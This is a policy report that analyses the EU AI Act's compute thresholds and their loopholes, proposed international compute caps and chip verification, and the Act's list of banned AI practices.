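### Contesting the EU presumption

Passing 10^25 does not settle a model's status under the AI Act. It creates a presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk", the category with the extra duties. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, can contest this. The European Commission describes the procedure:

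1. The provider estimates the total before the main training run. If it expects to pass 10^25, it has two weeks to notify the Commission.
2. It may argue in the notification that the model is an exception, usually because it does not match the most advanced models. Its evidence can include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished.
3. The Commission decides whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The provider's duties continue in the meantime.
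4. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end. The provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

A provider cannot get a model out of the category by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards still belongs there, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties.

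A provider's case for exemption gets stronger as the frontier advances, because its model is compared with "the most advanced" models at the time. A new model with the same index score as Llama 3.1 405B would have trailed GPT-6 Astra by 37 points in September 2026, so its provider would have had a strong case even if training had used nearly four times the compute threshold. The comparison can therefore exempt some models that a fixed threshold would cover unnecessarily. Its weakness is that a provider can base its case on forecasts of what an unfinished model will be able to do, and Heim and Koessler considered such forecasts highly unreliable.

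The Commission can designate a strong model below 10^25, and Kimi K2.5 would be an obvious candidate. But the duty to notify depends on compute until the Commission adds other criteria. The developer of a model like Kimi K2.5 could therefore have safety duties without having to notify the Commission, which would have to discover the model's abilities itself.

### The one-third rule

Many companies start from somebody else's model and train it further. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes responsible for the result, so the European Commission proposed a test. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk.

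Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the one-third threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could modify it with three times the compute DeepSeek used for all of R1 and still not count as a provider.

The one-third threshold covers almost nobody at present, as the Commission acknowledges. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The threshold exempts the thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but also people who strip the safeguards from a published model, since that takes very little compute. The Commission says it chose a third because an original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The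 provider can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, but it cannot stop them once the weights are public.

The rule also seems to leave a gap around the 10^25 threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.6 × 10^24, the total is 1.06 × 10^25. The first company never passed the threshold, and the second is not a provider because it used less than a third of the original amount. A third company could then add more. The Commission could respond by designating the model. Its one-third figure is also only indicative, so it may consider how much the modification changed the model's abilities.

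### Better algorithms

If better algorithms raise efficiency by a factor of r each year, an ability that took C₀ operations takes C₀ / r^t after t years.

| Years later | Compute needed if efficiency triples each year | Compute needed if it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

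If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, then after two years a developer needs only about a tenth of the compute to train an equally capable model. If it improves sixfold each year, the same reduction takes 15 months. At the faster rate, a model that first took 10^25 operations to train would take fewer than 10^23 within three years, which is below the European Commission's usual minimum for treating a model as general-purpose.

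Anthropic uses the slower rate in its example of a normal year, and some models in Epoch's data suggest that it is not too high. Gemma 3 27B beat GPT-4 two years later with about a tenth of the compute, which implies that efficiency improved slightly more than threefold a year. The comparison is rough because public benchmarks may overstate newer models' abilities, and a small model can improve by learning from stronger models' outputs rather than through a better algorithm.

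Chips are getting cheaper too. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together with threefold algorithmic progress each year, this would reduce the chip cost of a $7 million model to about $400,000 in two years. More people could then afford to train models with the abilities that worried lawmakers, without their training runs coming near the threshold.

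### Distillation, reinforcement learning and compute at use

Distillation is a faster way to get below a threshold. Suppose a company trains a large "teacher" model with 5 × 10^25 operations, uses 5 × 10^23 to generate answers from it, and trains a small "student" model on those answers with 2 × 10^24. Under the European Commission's method, the operations used to generate the answers count towards the student's total if the answers are private, but those used to train the teacher do not. The student's total is 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the 10^25 threshold, although its teacher was trained with five times the threshold.

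A practical reason to leave the teacher model's compute out of the student's total is that the student's developer may have bought access to a rival's model and not know how much compute went into it. New York's legislature avoided this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Negotiations with the governor later brought the act much closer to California's law, which has no distillation clause.

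Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can now depend on whether the rule counts reinforcement learning after pretraining. Pretraining used to take nearly all of the compute, so in 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only that. They argued that the known relationships between compute and performance were for pretraining, and that measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical for developers. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. If a developer spent 8 × 10^24 operations on pretraining and 4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, Heim and Koessler's method would put the model below the EU threshold, while the Commission's method would put it above, at 1.2 × 10^25. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

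Even a threshold that counts all training compute can miss the more capable model. GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index, though by Epoch's estimates it took about a sixth of the compute. Epoch attributes this to OpenAI getting better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a bigger pretraining run. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover GPT-4.5 and exempt GPT-5, while one of 10^25 would cover both. The reversal may have been temporary, since Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had scaled up reinforcement learning.

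Heim and Koessler foresaw part of this, noting that improvements after pretraining could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They suggested that regulators might set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. But they did not expect such techniques to let a model match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. Six months later, DeepSeek-R1 came within a point of Grok 3, which used a hundred times as much compute. Better pretraining accounts for some of that result, so it does not fully refute their expectation, but a tenfold margin would have been too small.

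Training compute thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses to answer. A model that reasons for longer can perform much better, as Astra's results at different effort levels showed, but its training compute stays the same. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in the compute used to run models would derail governance based on these thresholds. A model below the threshold could perform like one above it if its user paid for enough computing.

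Because of the expense, a criminal with a small budget might not be able to run a model for long enough, but a state could. Ord distinguishes this from a company using the extra computing inside its laboratory to produce material for training the next model. The Commission's method would count at least part of that computing, as privately generated training data.

### Small models for biology

Specialised biological tools typically need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The formula above gives roughly 2 × 10^24 operations for its training, twenty times the 2023 order's threshold for biological data but well under 10^25.

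Since the order was revoked, no law in the table has had a separate threshold for biology. The EU's rules probably would not cover a model like Evo 2 even if it were much larger, because they apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission gives the example of a model built only for weather or physical systems, which the rules do not cover even if its training used more than 10^23 operations.

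A lower threshold for biology would not necessarily solve this. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds suit biological tools, because researchers had found less evidence that more compute reliably improves them, and data quality matters much more. A low threshold would also cover many academic laboratories. A rule based on training data rather than compute, for example one covering models trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses, might match the risk better.

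### What counts as training

Developers can also try to reduce the compute that legally counts toward a threshold without changing the model much. The European Commission anticipated several ways of doing this, but some of its answers are stronger than others.

| What the developer does | The Commission's treatment | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Calls pretraining and later training separate models | Treats all of a provider's work after the start of the main run as one model | Having an independent company do the later training |
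| Trains two models and merges their weights | Adds the compute of both | Little |
| Generates artificial training data in a separate project | Counts it, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | Publishing the data |
| Describes costly runs as research | Exempts work that improved the model only by teaching the staff something | Disputes over what the work contributed |
| Trains a large model and sells a distilled one | Leaves out the large model's training | A large saving |
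| Keeps the large model inside the company | Treats it as on the EU market only in some cases, such as when it is essential to a service for others | Using it for research |

Whether the computing used to generate training data counts toward a threshold can depend on how the developer labels the work. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts, but if a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, none of it counts. A developer with both good and bad batches could reasonably describe the bad ones as rejected samples or as a failed experiment, and an auditor would need the developer's internal records to decide which they were.

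Together, the last two rows create the largest loophole. A company could train a very large model outside the EU, use it only for research and sell a distilled version in Europe. The distilled model would be under the 10^25 threshold, and the large one would never reach the European market. The Commission could still act if the distilled model matched the most advanced ones, but it would be relying on a capability test, which the compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary at this stage.

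Developers are more likely to evade a compute threshold if crossing it has serious consequences. Notification and testing cost little compared with a frontier training run, so few companies would redesign their training to avoid them. The pause that the Sanders-Casar bill attaches to 10^25 would give them a much stronger incentive. Gaps that are tolerable in a trigger for notification and testing could therefore be serious in a ban that used the same threshold and counting method.

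### Adjusting or replacing the threshold

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged their purpose, since existing laws used them mainly to select models for closer examination.

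Their reply holds for over-coverage, because the developer of a harmless model that passes the threshold only has to do some paperwork and tests. It is weaker on under-coverage. If the first filter misses a dangerous model, the model may never be examined, and the evidence since 2024 has mostly supported Hooker on this point. The EU is better protected than the American states because it can designate a model below its threshold, while California's law relies on the threshold alone.

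Regulators could adjust the threshold, but there are good reasons to move it in either direction. They would have to lower it to keep covering the same abilities as algorithms improve, from 10^25 to about 10^24 after two years at the slower rate above, which would bring in small companies and universities. They would have to raise it to keep covering only a few leading developers, which Belfield assumed would happen. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold could rise if experience showed that models just above it were safe, or if society became better at withstanding attacks.

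The AI Act does not resolve this conflict. It requires the Commission to update the threshold to "reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware changes how many developers can afford to train a model with a given amount of compute, but not what that model can do.

Laws also differ in how quickly their thresholds can be changed. The Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. Under S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to the text published by AGORA. With efficiency tripling every year, a two-year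 delay would leave the threshold about nine times too high for the abilities it was meant to cover.

A threshold could instead count each model's "effective compute", the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the algorithms of some reference date. Because DeepSeek-R1 outscores GPT-4 on Epoch's index, its effective compute measured against GPT-4 is at least GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25, about six times what R1 used. A threshold of 10^25 in effective compute would therefore cover R1.

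This measure comes closer to what lawmakers want to measure, but it loses most of the advantages of compute. Nobody knows the figure until the model is trained and tested, and the result depends on the choice of test. A developer could make its model underperform to lower the figure, and verifying the figure could require access to trade secrets. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators not use the measure yet, though companies can use it internally. They imagined that a standard set of benchmarks might one day make the measure as familiar as GDP per head.

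Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test for developers would cover everything a big company built, including GPT-5 and distilled versions of larger models. The company's accounts would be easier to check than its training records, and the company would stay within the law's scope despite algorithmic progress. Spending also works better than the revenue test in California's law, under which a start-up with billions from investors but no products on sale would escape the heavier duties.

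A spending test misses developers that build capable models cheaply. A company that distils other people's models might spend far less than $1 billion and still publish a model close to the frontier. Lawmakers could cover it by applying the duties to any developer that exceeds either a spending or a compute threshold, or by letting the regulator designate particular models, as the EU does. A university laboratory with a dangerous biological model would fall below both thresholds, and probably only a rule written for biology would cover it.

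## Compute caps and how they could be checked

A compute cap is an amount of training compute or computing capacity that nobody may exceed. Covering a harmless model is a much more serious mistake under a cap than under a threshold that only triggers duties, because the cap prohibits anyone from building the model.

A compute threshold that triggers review can be set at the frontier, because the regulator then examines each model that crosses it. A cap involves no such review, so it has to be set below the amount of compute at which models become dangerous, with room for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a cap meant to last two years without revision can be at most a ninth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model today. Nobody knows how much compute that is, which helps explain why two proposals to prevent superintelligence set caps that differ by a factor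 of a thousand.

### A treaty with a low ceiling

The lower cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a complete treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its limits on training are:

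| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23, on a model that already existed when the treaty began | Forbidden |

MIRI's team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. They chose 10^24 operations because it is slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. They expected models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and wanted a buffer in case algorithms improved. They describe all the numbers as guesses.

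The separate cap on later training deals with models that people already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using the published models, so the treaty would stop anyone from substantially improving them. The cap is strict compared with the EU's one-third rule, which lets a company modify Llama 3.1 405B with about 130 times as much compute as the cap allows before the company counts as the provider.

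The draft also would not require inspectors to test for superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but states would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation was trying to build it.

Owners would have to move any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a site that their government had declared to the treaty body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, running at half speed with low-precision arithmetic, would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the main cap of 10^24.

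The cap on later training is harder to check this way. The same 16 chips would reach 10^23 operations in about ten weeks, so somebody could illegally retrain a published model on computers that no inspector knew about.

### A high ceiling and a speed limit

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sets the cap at 10^27 operations. Aguirre works with the Future of Life Institute but wrote the essay in his own name. When he published it in March 2025, he said no system had yet been trained with that much compute.

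| Model | Training compute (Epoch AI's estimate) | Compared with MIRI's cap | Compared with Aguirre's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 times | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6 times | 0.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 times | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66 times | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times | 50% |

MIRI's cap would prohibit training any of these models again. Of the models whose training compute Epoch has estimated, Grok 4 comes closest to Aguirre's cap. Epoch has no estimate for several newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of them may already have exceeded Aguirre's cap.

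Aguirre would also limit systems to 10^20 operations a second. That is about the top speed of 100,000 H100s, which would reach his training cap in roughly four months. The speed limit partly addresses Ord's complaint that training thresholds ignore the compute a model uses to answer.

His method of counting closes some of the gaps in existing laws. He adds up every computation that could have changed a model's output, including the training of any larger model that produced its training data. A distilled model's total would therefore include its teacher's compute. If I read the method correctly, it would also combine compute across a group of agents, because the compute behind one agent's message would count towards the output of every agent that read it. But the count leaves out the compute behind any input that a person has significantly changed. A developer could pay people to edit machine-written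 training data and argue that the compute used to produce it no longer counts.

Aguirre intends the cap as a backstop against superintelligence. He also wants to prevent human-level AI, but he does not expect a cap this high to stop it. For that he relies on licences and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless.

### A freeze on construction

In March 2026, six months before his superintelligence bill, Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, capping computing capacity at its level on the day the bill becomes law.

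A site would count as an AI data centre if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also count if it drew more than 20 megawatts and had either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each. This physical test is easy to apply, but it doesn't depend on whether the site is used for AI, so a large, liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would meet it.

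The freeze would be a weak limit on AI development at first, because owners could keep using existing sites to train models of any size. A 20-megawatt site can power about 14,000 H100s if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. At the speed MIRI assumes, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about three months. The freeze would limit developers more over time, as they wanted larger training runs than existing sites could handle. It might even reduce capacity, because the bill does not specify whether replacing worn-out chips with newer ones counts as an upgrade.

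To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth with the public, and guarantee that new data centres would not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. The legislation would also have to end the freeze expressly. Only the approval requirement has much to do with dangerous capabilities, so the moratorium could continue after the safety problem was solved.

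The Energy Department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Its quarterly reports would cover each site's energy, water, noise and jobs, but not its chips or the models trained there. The department could therefore enforce the freeze without learning whether developers were complying with a cap on training compute.

### Finding the chips

Checking a training cap starts with counting the chips that factories make. Scher and colleagues describe a supply chain with very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require, and two or three companies dominate the special memory. According to Belfield, many steps involve one to three firms, whereas each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could count new chips with existing methods, by visiting factories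 and tracking each shipment until the chips are installed at a declared site. China's growing chip industry would be harder to track without the Chinese government's help.

Counting new chips doesn't show where existing ones are. To look for those, governments can use sellers' records, order owners to report their chips, and have police question the technicians who build data centres. The treaty would give states 120 days to list their clusters and move them to declared sites. Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips will matter even if new ones soon far outnumber them, because a secret project needs only enough unmonitored chips for its own training run, so the danger depends on their absolute number.

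Intelligence services would look for undeclared sites by checking satellite images, heat and electricity use. How well this works depends on the size of the site. The table combines MIRI's judgements about detection with the time a cluster would need to exceed each cap, using the same speed assumptions as before.

| H100s in the cluster | Could outsiders find it? | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
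|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, it is hard to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Perhaps only with great difficulty | 4 months | 320 years |

A low cap is much harder to verify than a high one. A project small enough to hide could not realistically exceed Aguirre's cap, but 1,000 hidden chips could exceed MIRI's in under two weeks. A training run might also be split across smaller clusters, so the draft would limit research on training across scattered sites. The lower cap gives more protection only if inspectors can find hidden clusters, and MIRI itself says they might miss some.

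Inspectors could demand access to suspicious sites up to 20 times a year in each country, and the host government would have 24 hours to let them in each time. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Its initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, whom the treaty would protect from retaliation and offer asylum. I think this veto is the draft's most serious weakness in verification, because these are the two governments that most need to check each other.

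### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out how companies are using them. Companies could legally go on running existing models, so a busy data centre would not prove a violation.

Using existing equipment, inspectors could require slow connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than when they answer users, so slowly connected chips could run models but not train large ones. The distinction between training and ordinary use may be getting less clear, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to produce answers.

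Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. These methods need access that no government now gives a rival. Belfield describes a less intrusive method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor does not learn what the chips are computing.

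The main disagreement is over controls inside the chips. Aguirre compares them to the features that let Apple lock a stolen phone, and thinks that current AI chips already have what a first version needs. He lists several possible controls:

- A chip could run only a fixed number of operations before it needed a new licence, and would stop if none arrived.
- A chip could refuse to connect to any chip not on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters.
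- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message quickly. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within t seconds is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres.

MIRI's team also wants such controls but does not trust today's chips to provide them. They cite an estimate that controls able to resist a capable state trying to cheat secretly would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might take only months. Until then, the treaty would keep inspectors at the sites, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. MIRI's caution seems right to me for a treaty between rivals, because these controls would have to withstand governments that own the chips and can take them apart, which is harder than protecting a phone from thieves.

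Even perfect chip controls would not show whether a model in ordinary use is helping to design its successor, which is harder to check. Scher and colleagues considered this a minor problem in August 2025 because models did not obviously seem capable of much AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI accounts for most of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. The estimate is very uncertain, but it makes the 2025 assumption look out of date. A treaty signed now would need to monitor use as well as training, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

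### Why MIRI would also limit research

Better algorithms would let developers train stronger models under the same cap, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if governments could.

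Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. That is about two years of normal progress from one idea, and inspectors might get no warning of the next one. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that a cap would be useless.

The treaty would therefore restrict research on training general-purpose AI more efficiently, on spreading training over many sites, and on better AI chips. States could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. I doubt officials could draw this line consistently, because a more efficient way to train a medical model may also work for a general one. A technical body would decide doubtful cases, and either the United States or China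 could veto its decisions.

Checking researchers would be harder than checking chips. The draft's methods are interviews, tracking where people work, and auditors inside organisations whose work is close to the prohibited kind. The draft estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number for intelligence services. But it acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

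Aguirre would not ban research. An international agency would lower his cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove that their systems were safe. To hold abilities constant while efficiency tripled each year, the agency would have to cut the cap from 10^27 to 10^24 in a little over six years. The cap would then be as low as MIRI's, and enforcing it would involve the same problem of finding small clusters. Aguirre sees the cap as a way to gain time, and he accepts that the amount of computation may become largely irrelevant and that governments would then need limits based on risk or capability.

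### Costs, surveillance and force

The effect on science depends heavily on which cap governments choose. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, far below even MIRI's monitoring line. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 used about twice as much compute as MIRI's cap allows, so its developers would need an exemption. The treaty lets its technical body exempt safe activities such as medical technology, but the body might not consider Evo 2 safe, because biology is one of the fields where people most fear misuse.

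A cap of 10^24 would also affect many more organisations than a cap at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, cloud companies often rent customers hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months, which is enough for a run of that size. So every large cloud company would have to check what its customers were training.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up America's technological lead. But they argue that people could keep using existing models, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the plan. Aguirre is more optimistic about existing models, quoting the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. Researchers whose projects need stronger models would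 still be held back, and the case for MIRI's cap depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

MIRI's team takes the surveillance objection most seriously, because its treaty would have governments track researchers and inspect their training data. They argue that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They would limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly and sharing control among countries. Aguirre's plan would collect less, because chips would report how much they computed but not the data or the model. He admits it would resemble nationalising computing power, but prefers that to a government taking over the most powerful AI. MIRI's team and Aguirre both defend the new powers by comparing them with an uncertain danger, but the powers would exist from the day the treaty took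 effect.

The treaty would also authorise force as a last resort. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb equipment that someone was using to build superintelligence, even in a country that had not joined. Members would promise not to retaliate, but non-members would not be bound by that promise, so an attack on one could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent. The treaty would forbid using force to take territory or change a government.

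Some people would rather wait until AI is clearly dangerous before imposing a cap. MIRI's team answers that nobody can reliably predict when that will be, and that once a dangerous model had been trained, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. The number of chips, and of places that have them, would also grow during the delay. This argument has become stronger since 2025 because companies have kept building data centres and training larger models.

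### What the United States and China have agreed

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that MIRI's treaty cannot work without both the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, a developer in a third country might catch up in a couple of years. In mid-2025, they judged that neither government was worried enough to stop.

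By early December 2026, no shared cap on training compute, chips or data centres appears to have followed that year's summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. But according to the findings in the data-centre bill, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms.

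The proposals differ on how to get China to agree. Aguirre would have the United States pause first, at his high cap, and warn that it might resume if others did not follow. Sanders' bill would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which today would probably include most American allies. Belfield would sell advanced chips only to countries whose regulation passed international inspection. Both export plans depend on China needing foreign chips, and will become less effective as China's own chip industry improves.

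## Prohibited uses: the EU AI Act's list of banned practices

Compute caps are still proposals, but the European Union has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5 of its AI Act lists the banned practices. With one exception, nobody may place an AI system on the EU market, put one into service or use one for a listed practice. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service covers supplying a system directly to its first user and building one for in-house use. The ban on use applies to "deployers", the Act's word for companies, public bodies and others who use AI in their work.

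Article 5 applies regardless of a model's size, so the Act's presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 operations is irrelevant to it. Using a small program to read emotions from faces in an office can violate Article 5, while offering or using GPT-6 Astra violates it only when the purpose is a listed practice. Providers based outside the EU must also comply if they sell there, according to the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but Orrick notes that this exemption does not cover Article 5.

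### The eight original bans

Two days after the bans took effect, the European Commission explained how it interprets them in *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on what the bans mean, as a Commission official stressed in Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025).

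| Practice | What Article 5 bans | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Distorting people's behaviour with subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Only if significant harm results or is likely |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting behaviour by exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Only if significant harm results or is likely |
| Social scoring | Rating people over time by their behaviour or personality and treating them worse as a result | Only if the treatment happens in an unrelated setting, or is unjustified or disproportionate |
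| Predicting crime | Predicting that a particular person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Face databases | Building facial recognition databases from images on the internet or security cameras | Only if the collection is untargeted |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are legal |
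| Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation from people's bodies | Sorting lawfully acquired biometric datasets is legal |
| Live facial recognition | Identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement | Police may do it for three purposes |

Many real cases depend on the last column. A bank may use AI to score loan applicants by their payment records, but not by skin colour or social network activity, which have nothing to do with the loan. Police may use AI to help assess a suspicion that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. The ban on predicting crime "solely" from profiling or personality traits invites disputes, because a police force that adds one past conviction to a personality profile could argue that its prediction is legal.

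The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers more than obvious fraud. Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, gives the example of a game that watches how children play and offers personalised rewards that get them addicted. Another example is AI that targets older people with deceptive offers.

### Manipulation: technique, distortion and harm

The manipulation ban, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, has three elements. All three must be present, according to *Forbudt brug af AI*, a fact sheet from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen.

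- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which work without the person noticing, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- **Distortion of behaviour.** The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they do something they would not otherwise have done. The provider need not have wanted this, because the ban covers techniques with that "objective" and techniques with that "effect".
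- **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to. The Danish agency counts harm as significant if it is serious for one person or if it affects many people.

Suppose a company sells a system that phones people in a relative's voice and asks them to transfer their savings. The voice is a deceptive technique, the victims would not otherwise have sent the money, and losing their savings is significant harm. The company breaks the ban by selling the system, and a gang that uses it also breaks the ban.

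The Commission's guidelines describe a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls just outside the ban because, although it changes behaviour, the Commission does not regard the stress of giving up cigarettes as significant harm.

Online shopping is harder to classify. Malay Mail's summary of the ban includes deceptive systems that push people to buy something, but leaves out the requirement of significant harm. On the Danish agency's reading, a system that tricks ten million customers into buying an unwanted shirt might cause significant harm, even though tricking one customer hardly does.

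The distortion element is probably the hardest to prove, because officials have to show what people would have done without the system. The best evidence may come from the company itself, since online businesses often show different versions of a page to different customers and compare the results. Officials could use those records to measure how much a technique changed people's decisions.

### Emotion recognition at work: data, setting and exception

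The ban on emotion recognition also has three elements: the system must infer emotions, be used in a workplace or educational institution, and rely on biometric data. The sentence that creates the ban includes only the first two. The Commission takes the third from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expression, voice or way of typing.

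Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's fact sheet on emotions also says the ban covers only systems that use biometric data. It classes tiredness and pain as physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover a camera that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep.

A call centre that analyses its employees' voices for signs of anger breaks the ban. The guidelines treat a system that analyses only customers' voices as outside the ban, because the customers are not at work there. Since both voices are in the same phone call, compliance may depend on a software setting that separates the speakers.

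The exception covers systems intended for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission reads it narrowly. Under its guidelines, an employer cannot justify general stress monitoring as a health measure, and "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft.

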